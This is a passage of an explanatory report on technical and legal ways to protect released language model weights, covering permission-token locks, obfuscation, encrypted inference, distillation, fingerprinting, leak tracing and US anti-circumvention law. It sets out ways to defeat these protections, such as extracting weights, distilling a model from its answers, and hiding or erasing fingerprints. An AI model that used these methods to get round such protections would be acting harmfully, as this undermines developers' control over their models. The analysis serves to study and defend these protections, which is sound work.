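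- **Fidelity.** With the right token, the answer is almost the same as the original model's: *d*(*M*_oml(*x*, *p*ₓ), *M*(*x*)) ≤ *ε*_utility.
- **Protection.** With any wrong token *p*, the answer is clearly worse: *d*(*M*_oml(*x*, *p*), *M*(*x*)) > *ε*_robust, where *ε*_robust is larger than *ε*_utility.
- **Overhead.** An authorized answer costs little extra: *T*(*M*_oml, (*x*, *p*ₓ)) ≤ (1 + *ε*_overhead) · *T*(*M*, *x*). If *ε*_overhead is 0.1, for example, it costs at most 10 percent more.

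The developer sees only *h*(*x*) and not the input, which protects the recipient's privacy. It can count the requests it approves, charge for them or cut off a customer, but it can't tell a harmless request from one for help making a nerve agent. The model itself would have to refuse the dangerous requests.

Cheng and colleagues define security with two games. In both, the attacker has the locked model, can inspect and alter every part of it, and can get tokens for up to *N* inputs.

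- **Extraction.** The attacker produces a model *M*′ that needs no tokens. A referee then draws a new input *x*\*, and the attacker wins if *d*(*M*′(*x*\*), *M*(*x*\*)) ≤ *ε*_utility.
- **Forgery.** The attacker sees a new input *x*\* and makes up a token *p*\*. The attacker wins if *d*(*M*_oml(*x*\*, *p*\*), *M*(*x*\*)) ≤ *ε*_utility.

A scheme is secure if no attacker with a given amount of time and a given *N* wins either game with more than a small probability. A good imitation counts as a win in the extraction game, so hiding the original weights isn't enough to make a scheme secure. The allowed probability can't always be tiny, because an attacker can win half the time by tossing a coin if the model answers yes-or-no questions.

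### An attacker who can buy every answer

Cheng and colleagues prove that no OML scheme is perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited tokens. If the model has a limited number of possible inputs, the attacker can get a token for each one and record the outputs. For example, a model that reads a 16-bit sensor value has only 65,536 possible inputs, so a table with one entry per input can replace it completely.

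Nobody could make such a table for a language model, because with 100,000 possible tokens there are 10^500 different prompts of 100 tokens. In the proof, the attacker instead collects answers to random inputs and trains a new model to reproduce them. As the number of answers grows, the new model's average error falls toward zero, provided it is a type of model that can match the original.

This theorem is less alarming than it sounds because it assumes an attacker with unlimited computing power, who could also break nearly all the encryption in use today. Its assumption of unlimited answers is a more realistic worry, since a paying customer may collect millions. Cheng and colleagues also calculate a limit on how many answers a developer can safely give out.

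### Obfuscation

Another of their theorems is more hopeful. It starts from the simple signature check that a technician could delete:

*C*(*x*, *p*) = *M*(*x*) if *p* is a valid signature for *h*(*x*), and useless noise otherwise.

The developer publishes an obfuscated version of this program, in which nobody should be able to find the check or the weights. According to Cheng and colleagues, this gives a secure OML scheme if "indistinguishability obfuscation" exists for the model in question and nobody can forge the signatures.

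Ideal obfuscation, often called black-box obfuscation, would be stronger. In *Obfuscation*, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2026) explains that an ideally obfuscated program reveals nothing beyond what someone could learn by sending inputs to a hosted copy. A developer could then let people download a model while revealing no more about it than an API would. Buterin also recounts a 2001 proof by Barak and colleagues that no method can ideally obfuscate every program.

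The proof relies on running a program on its own code. The program contains two long passwords, *α* and *β*, and a secret message. If the input is *α*, the program returns *β*. If the input is another program, it runs that program on *α* and reveals the message if the result is *β*. Someone who can only send inputs to a hosted copy would have to guess a password, but someone who downloads the program can feed it its own code and read the message, however well the code is disguised. This example is contrived and doesn't rule out an ideal obfuscation of a language model, but it means a developer can't count on a general method to provide one.

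Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) promises less. Take two programs of the same size that always give the same answers, such as one that computes (*a* + *b*)(*a* − *b*) and one that computes *a*² − *b*². Someone who receives an obfuscated version of one of them can't tell which it was. In the formal definition in *Registered Attribute-Based Encryption with Publicly Verifiable Certified Deletion, Everlasting Security, and More* (2026), every efficient test *D* has to satisfy

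|Pr[*D*(iO(*C*₀)) = 1] − Pr[*D*(iO(*C*₁)) = 1]| ≤ negl(*λ*),

where *C*₀ and *C*₁ are the two programs and negl(*λ*) shrinks very quickly as the security parameter *λ* grows.

The proof that iO would give a secure lock is convincing for forgery, because anyone who gets a good answer without permission must have forged a signature. It is less convincing for extraction. Cheng and colleagues argue that a method for cutting the check out of the obfuscated program would also work on a second program that behaves identically but thoroughly mixes the check with the model. They don't show that such a program exists. iO guarantees only that the published version hides about as much as any equivalent program of the same size could, which helps if at least one of those programs hides the model.

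### How far obfuscation is from running a model

Cryptographers know how to build iO from reasonable assumptions, but the result is far too slow to use. The standard design nests several layers of encryption and repeats much of the work for every bit of the input. Buterin puts its running time somewhere above *λ*^10, where *λ* is usually 100 or 120, so it is more than 10^20 even at the lower value.

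The size of obfuscated programs has improved more, at least in theory. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) reviews early methods that turned a simple formula with *s* gates (basic logical steps) into a program whose size grew as *s*^10.92, and later as *s*^5. A newer method produces a program about twice the size of the original, plus a term that depends on the security level, input length and number of sequential steps. One pass through a network with 8 billion weights might take around 10^12 gates. For that many gates, *s*^5 is 10^60 and 2*s* is 2 × 10^12, though the newer method's extra term could still be very large.

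In *Diamond iO*, Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025) reduce the running time by replacing the repeated encryption with multiplications of large tables of numbers. They estimate that this step is at least 2^118 times faster than before and now accounts for less than 10^−31 percent of the total. Speeding it up further would make almost no difference, and the rest of the computation is still far too slow. Vitalik Buterin, in *Obfuscation (Part II)* (2026), calls the total "planetary" instead of galactic, and notes that the design relies on assumptions that have been tested much less.

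One goal for 2026 in PSE's *Machina iO*, a research roadmap from the Ethereum community, was to obfuscate and run a program with at least 64 bits of input. By comparison, a 1,000-token prompt contains about 17,000 bits.

Another approach, local mixing, does not rely on mathematical proof. Vitalik Buterin's *Obfuscation (Part III)* (2026) describes software that adds junk gates to a program, shuffles them, and repeatedly replaces small groups of gates with different ones that do the same thing. Its designers hope that years of attacks and repairs will make it trustworthy, as happened with ordinary encryption, and that AI will speed this up. Buterin calls it "a wild and risky bet" because similar attempts have repeatedly failed. It is still too risky for valuable weights, because if someone broke it, developers couldn't replace the copies people had already downloaded.

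Buterin points out that even a perfectly obfuscated program can be copied, so a hidden limit on the number of answers would fail just as it does in a virtual machine restored from a snapshot. In the OML design, the developer can still revoke access by refusing to sign new requests, but the recipient must contact the developer about every prompt.

### Running a model on encrypted weights

Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) is much closer to practical use. It can add and multiply encrypted numbers, which is most of what a neural network does, and simple formulas can approximate the rest. Cheng and colleagues turn this into a lock:

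1. The developer creates a public key for encrypting and a private key for decrypting. It encrypts every weight and publishes the encrypted weights with the public key.
2. The recipient encrypts a prompt with the public key and runs the network on the encrypted numbers. The result is an encrypted answer.
3. The recipient sends this answer to the developer with a permission token.
4. The developer checks the token, decrypts the answer and sends it back.

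The recipient does nearly all the computing but can't read any answer until the developer decrypts it. The developer can therefore revoke access immediately by stopping decryption, without relying on a trustworthy clock or honest software on the recipient's machine. However, there can be no grace period, so an outage at the developer cuts off every recipient at once. The model also can't be used on a network without an outside connection. In practice, this is close to hosted access, except that the recipient supplies the computers.

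The scheme may also be no more private than hosted access, because a developer that decrypts an answer can read it. Cheng and colleagues describe a second version in which both keys are secret and the encrypted prompt serves as the permission, so the recipient has to send the developer the plaintext prompt. They suggest that the developer encrypt the prompt inside a trusted execution environment, which would keep the developer from reading it. But the recipient would then have to trust sealed hardware that the developer owns, so a hospital that wanted a local model to keep its scans in the building would gain very little.

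In the public-key version, the recipient could hide an answer from the developer by adding random numbers to it while it is still encrypted, then subtracting them after the developer decrypts the sum. But the developer could not tell what it was decrypting, so a dishonest recipient could submit encrypted weights instead of an answer. If each request contains 100,000 numbers, roughly one score for each possible next token, decrypting all the weights of an 8-billion-weight model would take 80,000 requests, or about 11 hours at two requests per second.

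The developer could prevent this by requiring proof that each encrypted answer came from running the model. Cheng and colleagues list such a proof as optional, but without it or some other check, the lock seems easy to defeat. Proving that an entire encrypted run was correct would add computation to an already slow method.

### The cost of homomorphic encryption

Each operation on encrypted numbers adds a small error, and the software must regularly refresh the numbers before the errors grow large enough to corrupt the result. Cheng and colleagues put the overhead at about 1,000 times in their slides and at 1,000 to 100,000 times in their paper. Some types of FHE work only with whole numbers, so the developer has to round the weights, which can make the answers worse.

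According to *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*, related protocols that keep both the weights and the prompts secret are also impractical for large-scale use of language models because they require orders of magnitude more resources than normal inference.

The newest result comes from the company Belfort, which ran the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 entirely on encrypted data, as De Poorter (2026) announced on November 30 in *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer*. On eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, Bel-0 starts answering within five seconds and then produces about two tokens per second, so a 500-token answer takes over four minutes. The company says Bel-0 is more than 20 times as fast as the best academic prototypes.

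Bel-0 is roughly 2,000 times slower than the unencrypted model could be, which is near the lower end of the range that Cheng and colleagues give. This estimate assumes 16 bits per weight, so the unencrypted model takes up 16 gigabytes. A B200 can read about 8 terabytes per second from its memory, so eight B200s could in theory read the whole model 4,000 times per second and produce a token each time.

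Bel-0 protects the user's prompts and answers, not the weights. The user holds the private key, and Belfort runs a model that anyone can download. Hiding the weights from the person running the model would probably be slower. Multiplying two encrypted numbers usually takes much more computation than multiplying an encrypted number by a known weight, and a network with secret weights has to do the former in nearly every layer. Encrypted weights also take up more memory. Belfort plans special hardware that should make encrypted AI cheaper than running models in-house by 2029, but that goal is for private prompts, not hidden weights.

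Cheng and colleagues suggest one use where the delay could be acceptable. A developer could host the model normally and also publish the locked version. Customers who suspected the developer had switched them to a cheaper model could run the locked version once and compare the answers.

Publishing encrypted weights also carries a long-term risk, because someone may later break the encryption. Most FHE relies on a problem called learning with errors (LWE), which requires an attacker to find secret numbers from many equations that are all slightly wrong. Practical systems mostly use versions with extra mathematical structure because they are faster. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group that reviews cryptographic discoveries, describes a new attack on some of these structured versions. The attack requires a large quantum computer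 and is far from practical against the encryption standards that the group examined, but the group expects improvements soon. Anthropic found no better attack on the unstructured versions. Anyone who has saved the encrypted weights can wait for better attacks, and the developer can't re-encrypt those copies.

### Programs that work once

In 2008, Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum proposed "one-time programs", which compute one answer and then stop working. A developer could use them to sell exactly 1,000 answers without approving or decrypting each one. Because users can copy ordinary software, the researchers assumed a very simple hardware device called a one-time memory. It stores two keys, gives the user whichever one they choose, and destroys the other.

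The developer writes the program as a network of gates and replaces the 0 and 1 on each wire with two random keys. Each gate becomes a small encrypted table that lets someone with one key for each incoming wire unlock exactly one key for the outgoing wire. A separate one-time memory holds the keys for each input bit. The user picks an input, receives one key per bit and works through the tables to the answer. To try a second input, they would need keys that no longer exist.

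The tables work only once, so the developer has to supply new ones for each run. A network with 8 billion weights does about 8 billion multiplications per token. If each takes 100 gates and each gate needs 32 bytes, the developer would have to send about 26 terabytes for every token. The owner would also have physical access to the one-time memories and could attack them, although they would be much simpler than a processor with a trusted execution environment and perhaps easier to secure.

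### Quantum copies

Under the no-cloning theorem of quantum physics, no machine can duplicate an unknown quantum state. In 2009, Scott Aaronson asked whether a developer could store a program in such a state, so that the user could run it but couldn't turn one working copy into two, an idea called quantum copy protection.

Quantum copy protection would stop users from duplicating a program, but not from running it repeatedly. Broadbent, Gutoski and Stebila pointed out in 2013 that quantum states alone aren't enough to make one-time programs, which can be run only once. If a program always gives the same answer to the same input, reading the answer hardly disturbs the state, so the user can reverse the computation and try another input.

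Copy protection can't work for a function that people can learn from its outputs, because the owner can run the program repeatedly. Suppose a program multiplies any number by a secret number. The owner enters 1, reads the secret and writes an ordinary program that does the same thing. The quantum state hasn't been copied, but nobody needs it anymore. The same applies to a complicated function if a reasonable number of outputs is enough to reconstruct it.

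Aaronson showed that any function that can't be learned efficiently from its outputs could be copy-protected if everyone had access to a certain idealized quantum device. In 2021, Ananth and La Placa showed, under cryptographic assumptions, that some of these functions can't be copy-protected without that device. Anyone who has a quantum program for one of them can turn it into an ordinary program that can be copied, using a trick similar to the one Barak and colleagues used against ideal obfuscation.

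Ananth and La Placa also proposed a more modest goal, secure software leasing. The developer lends the recipient a quantum program and tests its quantum state when the recipient returns it. If the state passes, the recipient can't have kept another copy that works with the developer's standard procedure for running such programs. An ordinary file can't provide comparable evidence, because a recipient can return or delete one copy and keep others. But the definition doesn't rule out that the recipient kept something that works with a different procedure. Leasing also doesn't stop a recipient who refuses to return the program from using it, although the developer at least knows that it's missing.

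Ananth and La Placa's leasing scheme covers simple functions such as password checks, which answer "no" to almost every input. Later work, such as *How to Copy-Protect Malleable-Puncturable Cryptographic Functionalities Under Arbitrary Challenge Distributions* (2025), studies copy protection for certain cryptographic functions. Copy-protecting the key to an encrypted model would not stop the weights from being copied, because a recipient who used the key once would have them in plaintext as ordinary data. To run a copy-protected model, the recipient would need a quantum computer that could handle a network with billions of weights, which is far beyond any that exists.

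Better quantum computers wouldn't stop customers from using a model's outputs to imitate it. A password check reveals almost nothing when it rejects a guess, but a language model gives a useful answer to almost every prompt. A customer can train an imitation on the answers they have paid for, and may be satisfied if it is nearly as good as the original.

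## Copying through answers, and marking copies to trace leaks

Even a lock that hides a model's weights perfectly doesn't prevent distillation, which is training another model on the original's answers. A developer can try to limit how many answers each recipient collects, or mark its copies in the hope of catching people who misuse them.

### How many answers are enough

Cheng and colleagues, who proposed the OML lock that requires permission for each prompt, also calculated how many answers are enough to imitate a model:

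*N* ≥ *C* · (*d* + log(1/*δ*)) / *ε*².

- *N* is the number of authorized answers the attacker collects.
- *ε* is the average error the attacker will accept. The error on each prompt is the squared difference between the two models' outputs, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- *δ* is the probability that the imitation turns out worse than *ε* because the attacker happened to collect unhelpful answers.
- *d*, the pseudo-dimension, measures how flexible the attacker's type of model is. It is the largest number of inputs for which, with a suitable threshold for each one, models of this type can produce every combination of outputs above and below the thresholds.
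- *C* is a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified.

The theorem assumes that the attacker draws prompts independently at random from the same source as the prompts later used to test the imitation. It also assumes that the models the attacker considers include a perfect copy, and that the attacker can find the model that best fits the answers.

The proof compares a model's error on the collected answers with its error on new prompts. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, the gap between them is at most *C*₁√((*d* + log(1/*δ*))/*N*) for every model the attacker considers, where *C*₁ is another constant. The original fits its own answers perfectly, so the best-fitting imitation does too, and its error on new prompts is therefore no larger than this bound. Requiring the bound to be at most *ε* and solving for *N* gives the formula, with *C* = *C*₁².

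Halving the tolerated error roughly quadruples the number of answers needed. Reducing *δ* adds far fewer answers because only its logarithm enters the formula. For models that answer yes or no, Cheng and colleagues give a different formula, in which halving the error only slightly more than doubles the number.

They conclude that a developer has to keep each attacker below a limit of this form. Staying below it doesn't make a model safe, because the theorem shows only that *N* answers are enough for one method of imitation, and a better method may need fewer.

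The formula also gives no usable number for a language model, because nobody knows *C* or *d* for one. If *C* were 1 and *d* were as large as the number of weights, imitating an 8-billion-weight model with an error of 0.1 would take 800 billion answers. Real attackers can manage with far fewer because they start with a model that already writes well, choose prompts about the skill they want, and don't mind if their model is worse at everything else. They also want useful text, and average squared error is a poor measure of usefulness.

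### Distillation in practice

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes a November 2024 project that used very few answers, about 5,000 from OpenAI's o1 model. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported selecting these answers and translating them with another OpenAI model. They then further trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages. According to the investigation, distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities, but it can transfer selected skills to a smaller model that costs less to run.

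US agencies describe distillation on a much larger scale. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), published in September, accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024. The agencies say the companies used middlemen to get around geographic restrictions, shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked them. They also say Moonshot AI trained its Kimi-K3 model on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

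People disagree about how much distillation helped Chinese developers. The agencies call it the "core" of the companies' strategy. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work called it only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. In a comment quoted by Just Security, Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, called it "part of the reason" for China's rapid progress.

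The companies collected a lot of answers, judging by the number of tokens, but that number doesn't measure how much their models improved. To measure that, someone would have to train the same model with and without the answers. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, more than six months after R1 came out, so it could at most have helped with later versions.

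In all these cases, the attackers used models that ran on the developers' servers or those of their cloud partners. White House official Michael Kratsios argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). That argument is weaker for a model on a recipient's machine, where the developer can detect much less.

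### Limiting answers on someone else's machine

The NSA, CISA and FBI advise AI companies to look for suspicious prompts and for new accounts that immediately use as much as they can. They also suggest subtly changing the answers sent to suspected distillers and sharing information with other providers. These measures all require access to the requests, which a developer that has handed over a model usually can't see. Under OML, the developer could count prompts but not read them.

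Without such a system, counting is difficult too, because a recipient can remove or reset a counter that isn't in secure hardware. Even a reliable count doesn't show what the recipient does with the answers. A server that produces 1,000 tokens per second generates a billion tokens in about 12 days. A bank with thousands of employees might need that many for ordinary work, so a limit low enough to stop distillation could make the model useless to the bank. Several customers could also each stay below their limit and combine their answers. If the software shows the probability of each possible next token, not just the chosen one, customers can learn more from each answer.

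The developer can also charge for every answer. Cheng and colleagues estimate the cost of imitating a model as the price per answer times the number of answers, plus the cost of training. At one cent each, a million answers would cost $10,000, and the 5,000 in the Shanghai project would cost $50. A price high enough to discourage a rival would first drive away many lawful customers.

### Secret prompts and deposits

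Since a developer can't reliably prevent copying, it can instead try to catch recipients who break their agreement. Cheng and colleagues designed OML 1.0 for companies that run a developer's model as a service for others. These hosts receive plaintext weights and can run and fine-tune them freely, but they have to pay for each use. The system works as follows:

1. The developer or a platform acting for it trains fingerprints (secret prompts with unusual responses) into the model.
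2. The host signs a license and pays a deposit.
3. For every user's prompt, the host asks the platform for a signed permission. The platform records the use and charges for it.
4. Testers pose as ordinary users and send some of the secret prompts to the host's service.
5. If the service gives the secret response but the platform has no record of that prompt, the host has used the model without reporting it and loses the deposit.

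The signed permissions also protect an honest host from false accusations. Testers could still try to frame a host by inventing a conversation, so the platform gives them the secret prompts but not the responses. If there are many testers, each gets different prompts, and the system works only if at least one of them isn't secretly working with the host.

Suppose a host fails to report a share *α* of its prompts, chosen at random, and testers send *n* independent probes. The host escapes only if it happens to report every probe, so

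Pr[caught] = 1 − (1 − *α*)^*n*.

If 5 percent of prompts go unreported, 100 probes catch the host with probability 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99.4 percent. Ten probes would catch it only 40 percent of the time. (An appendix to the paper uses *α* for the reported share instead, and mislabels the probability of getting caught as the probability of escaping.)

The deposit makes cheating unprofitable. If a host serves 10 million prompts a month at a tenth of a cent each, hiding 5 percent of them saves $500. With a $10,000 deposit and 100 probes a month, the host would lose about $9,940 on average. But that deposit wouldn't stop the host from selling the weights to a competitor for $1 million. To discourage a sale, the deposit would have to be about as large as the sale price, and few customers could afford that.

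OML 1.0 also gives up some privacy, because in its detailed design the host sends each user's prompt to the platform to get permission.

### How many fingerprints fit in a model

A tester can use each fingerprint only once, because checking it can reveal the secret to the host, who can then remove it. At 100 checks a month, 1,000 fingerprints would last ten months. Cheng and colleagues trained about 1,000 into Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, while keeping its accuracy close to the original's. A later method added 24,576 to a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights without lowering its scores on standard tests.

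Hosts often fine-tune a model for lawful reasons, which can accidentally erase its fingerprints. Cheng and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning their marked models on about 50,000 instructions.

| Fingerprints before fine-tuning | Fingerprints after | Share that survived |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 63 | 98% |
| 256 | 254 | 99% |
| 1,024 | 712 | 70% |
| 2,048 | 962 | 47% |
| 4,096 | 1,049 | 26% |
| 8,192 | 1,171 | 14% |

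Adding more fingerprints therefore helped less and less. Going from 1,024 to 8,192 fingerprints left only 459 more that survived. If 70 percent of fingerprints work, 100 probes have about a 97 percent chance of catching a host that hides 5 percent of its prompts, and getting back to 99.4 percent takes about 145 probes.

Some fingerprints also failed when a host placed standing instructions before each user's prompt. In the basic Mistral model, only 62 percent worked. Training with sample instructions raised this to as much as 99 percent, but lowered the model's average score on other tasks from 0.55 to 0.46. In a version of the model trained to follow instructions, the same training raised the share from 47 to 98 percent with no loss on other tasks.

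### Hosts that try to hide the fingerprints

*Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) studies hosts that deliberately avoid detection, a harder test for fingerprints than accidental damage. Several members of the team had also worked on OML. The team assumed that the host has the weights and knows the fingerprinting method, but does not know the secret prompts and has no other model of equal quality.

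They attacked ten fingerprinting methods. Against eight of them, every fingerprint check failed. Against the other two, 94 and 65 percent failed. The models remained useful for ordinary users. The attacks exploited four weaknesses:

- Many checks require the exact secret response, so slightly changing the model's output can make them fail.
- A model is often unusually certain of a response it has memorized, which helps the host recognize it.
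- Some secret prompts look like random text, so the host can filter them out.
- Some methods leave a statistical pattern in ordinary answers, which the host can learn and remove.

A developer can defeat the simplest attack by accepting looser matches. But Nasery and colleagues found stronger attacks that also worked against looser checks, and looser checks make it easier to accuse an innocent host.

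A partly successful attack may not be enough to protect a host that reports nothing. If 94 percent of checks fail independently, 100 probes will still produce at least one secret response 99.8 percent of the time. The same attack is much more helpful to a host that hides only 5 percent of its prompts, since 100 probes would then catch it about 26 percent of the time. A host that can recognize the probes can report just those and hide everything else.

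*MEraser* (2025), a study of how to erase fingerprints, found a tradeoff between secrecy and reliability in existing fingerprinting methods. *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) suppressed secret responses by running several models together and comparing their answers. This did not reduce the models' combined performance, but it requires more computing power than running one model.

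Newer fingerprints survive ordinary changes better. *KinGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning completely erased an earlier fingerprint, Chain&Hash, but that its own method, which teaches the model a body of knowledge instead of isolated responses, held up well. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that most of its fingerprints survived fine-tuning on two text datasets and that they still worked after the weights were rounded. These results are encouraging for a developer whose customers adapt a model in good faith. They are weaker evidence about a host that is looking for the fingerprints, which is the kind of host the deposit is meant to deter.

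Distillation can also remove fingerprints. Cheng and colleagues warn that a new model trained on a marked model's answers might perform as well without learning the secret responses. The recipient would then have a copy with neither the lock nor the fingerprint.

### Finding out whose copy leaked

If every copy has the same fingerprint, a match shows that a service uses the developer's model but not who leaked it. *EmbTracker* (2026) describes this problem in federated learning, in which several organizations train a model together without sharing their data. Each organization has the full model, so a shared mark proves only that a leaked copy came from the group. *ZK-Trace* (2026) points out that a method can be good at one task and useless for another. For example, some watermarks survive distillation but can't identify the leaker.

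A developer can identify who leaked a model by giving each recipient a copy with different fingerprints, but recipients who work together can compare their copies. If three copies respond differently to a prompt, the group can refuse to answer it or give the most common response. Either method hides every fingerprint when no two copies share one.

*Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes putting each fingerprint in a random selection of copies. When a suspicious service gives a fingerprint's secret response, every copy with that fingerprint gets one point, and the copies with the most points are the likely source. When each copy had a 0.243 probability of getting each fingerprint, the method identified groups of three source copies almost perfectly with more than 2,048 fingerprints in total.

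If each copy contains 24.3% of 2,048 fingerprints, or about 500, all three copies in a group share about 2,048 × 0.243³, or 29. The group can't discover these by comparing copies, because all three give the same response. If the group answers only when its copies agree, each of its copies gets about 29 points, while a copy outside the group gets about seven.

Groups that use cleverer strategies are much harder to trace. Cheng and colleagues prove that a developer could still identify at least one member with high probability, but their method needs several fingerprints for every possible group. With 1,000 recipients and groups of three, there are about 166 million groups, far more than the number of fingerprints anyone has fitted into a model.

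Recipients can also average the weights of several models to weaken the marks. The evidence on whether this works is contradictory. Cheng and colleagues cite an early study in which a method called instructional fingerprinting survived averaging whenever the combined model remained useful. In the *KinGuard* tests, combining a marked model with another quickly erased a fingerprint of that type. *BlackCATT* (2026), another study of federated learning, found that giving each participant a different mark wasn't enough to resist groups working together. Training the marks to survive averaging helped, but a participant could still leak an earlier version of the model, which had weaker marks and lower quality.

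Even a correct match identifies only the copy that leaked. A customer's employee may have leaked it without the employer's knowledge, as happened with Mistral's model, or someone may have broken into the customer's server. The developer needs other evidence to find out which, but it can start its investigation with that customer.

### Private use

Tracing works best on a known customer who has a deposit and a business to lose, and whom the developer could sue. Testers can only send secret prompts to a service they can reach, so they can't check a leaked copy that a criminal group runs on its own computers. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that OML 1.0 doesn't catch private use, and that the developer can't withdraw access once a host has the model.

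A deposit can pay for lost fees, but it can't undo an attack on a hospital's network. Cheng and colleagues say that for high-risk uses "harm cannot be monetized" and that the developer has to approve each request before the model answers. OML 1.0 checks only after the model has answered.

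## Laws against breaking technical locks

A developer that traces a leak to a customer still needs a legal claim, and the customer may reply that it only decrypted a file on its own computer. In the United States, section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), passed in 1998, can make that decryption unlawful even if the customer shares nothing afterward. Many other countries have similar laws. However, lawmakers had films, music, books and software in mind, and it is uncertain whether these laws cover model weights.

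### What section 1201 bans

The text of the statute, in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Chapter 12*, contains three bans:

- Nobody may circumvent a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a work protected by copyright.
- Nobody may make, import, offer or supply a tool for circumventing such an access control. This applies if the tool's main purpose is circumvention, if it has little other commercial use, or if the supplier markets it for circumvention.
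- Nobody may supply a similar tool for defeating a measure that protects a copyright owner's rights, such as a control that lets people watch a film but not duplicate it.

Defeating a copy control oneself isn't on the list, but the copying that follows is often an infringement anyway.

Circumvention includes decrypting a work, or bypassing, removing or deactivating the access control, without the copyright owner's permission. A measure "effectively controls access" if people ordinarily need information or a process that the owner has authorized, such as a decryption key, to access the work. The measure doesn't have to be strong, and courts applied the law to DVDs even though their encryption was weak. However, a request alone is not enough. Sookman (2025), in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI*, reports a ruling that robots.txt, a file that website owners use to ask automated programs to stay away, does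 not effectively control access.

The ban on tools applies even to people who haven't copied anything. In *Corley*, film studios sued the publisher of a hacker magazine that had posted DeCSS, the program for unlocking DVDs, and linked to other sites that offered it. The appeals court accepted that computer code is speech, but upheld an order against both the posting and the links because the order targeted what the program did.

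Anyone injured by a violation can sue for either their actual losses plus the violator's profits, or statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, device, offer or service. The $2,500 maximum for a single extraction is trivial compared with the cost of training a leading model, so a developer would try to prove its actual losses. A supplier that distributed 10,000 copies of a circumvention tool could owe $2 million to $25 million if a court counted each copy separately. Judges can also order the destruction of devices or products involved in the violation, but only those the violator still has.

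Criminal penalties apply only to people who act willfully and for commercial advantage or private financial gain. The maximum for a first offense is a $500,000 fine and five years in prison. Someone who gives extracted weights away on principle might owe damages but probably hasn't committed this crime.

Digital Law Online argues that the law works mainly by keeping tools for breaking locks from being readily available to people without technical skill, not by stopping everyone who can break them. The law could therefore help against ordinary customers, but much less against skilled recipients.

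### Applying the ban to weights

To use section 1201 against a customer who extracted a model, the developer would have to establish four points:

1. The weights are a work protected by copyright.
2. The lock effectively controls access to them.
3. The customer circumvented the lock without the copyright owner's permission.
4. No exception applies.

Copyright is the weakest point in a section 1201 claim over locked model weights, because the section covers only locks that protect copyrighted works. It doesn't forbid breaking even an excellent lock on a list of random numbers, for example, because nobody owns a copyright in the list.

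### Who, if anyone, owns copyright in weights

US copyright protects original works by human authors. A model's developers choose the data, architecture and training method, but software sets the billions of individual weights. The Copyright Office doesn't seem to have decided whether a developer can own copyright in the weights, though its 2023 guidance on AI-generated material suggests that a developer can't. The Office refuses to register material that a machine produces automatically without creative input from a person. It compares prompts to instructions for a commissioned artist, because the machine determines how they are carried out. Choosing training data arguably gives a developer even less control over any one weight than a prompt gives a user over a picture.

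In March 2025, a US federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that a work needs a human author to be copyrighted. That case concerned a picture whose owner had named a machine as its only author, so it doesn't settle whether copyright covers model weights. Writing about EU law in *Are AI models' weights protected databases?*, Sousa e Silva (2024) also stresses that an automated process generates these models and that nobody individually writes them.

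Another objection is that weights are purely functional. US copyright doesn't cover processes, systems or methods of operation, however someone writes them down. Weights mean nothing to a human reader and exist to be multiplied by other numbers, so a court could treat them as part of a method of calculation.

US courts have protected compiled software under copyright since the 1980s, and developers can argue that weights are similar because both are long strings of numbers that a machine produced and few people can read. The comparison is imperfect because a compiler translates a program that somebody wrote, whereas training doesn't translate anything the developer wrote. A developer could also rely on its creative choice of training data, much as the editor of an anthology can own copyright in the selection. A company that carefully picked 10,000 example conversations would have a better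 claim than one that downloaded most of the web, but it would still have to show that the weights contain a recognizable part of its selection.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, a May 2025 report on training, concludes that weights can contain a copy of a training work if the model has memorized a substantial part of the work's protected expression. The Office had released only a pre-publication version of the report, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *SCOTUS Ruling Re-Opens the Door on the Copyright Office’s AI Training Report*.

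A developer could try to exploit this reasoning by training a model to memorize a text that the developer owns, then arguing that the lock controls access to that text. But many developers are defending themselves against authors who say that models contain copies of their books. OpenAI told the Copyright Office that weights are just "large strings of numbers", and an opponent could cite that statement in a lawsuit over locked weights. If other people own the memorized texts, the developer has a different problem, because the statute refers to the copyright owner's permission.

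No court appears to have ruled on a developer's copyright in its own weights. Recent cases have concerned copyright in other people's works. According to IP Defender's *UK Court Rules AI Model Weights Not Infringing Copies*, the UK High Court rejected a claim by the picture agency Getty because the model had never stored Getty's images. A Munich court, by contrast, accepted evidence that a music model's weights had retained protected works.

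British law may give developers a stronger claim to ownership, because it protects some computer-generated works that have no human author. AIMultiple's *Generative AI Copyright* notes a proposal to abolish this protection, but the protection stays in force unless Parliament changes the law.

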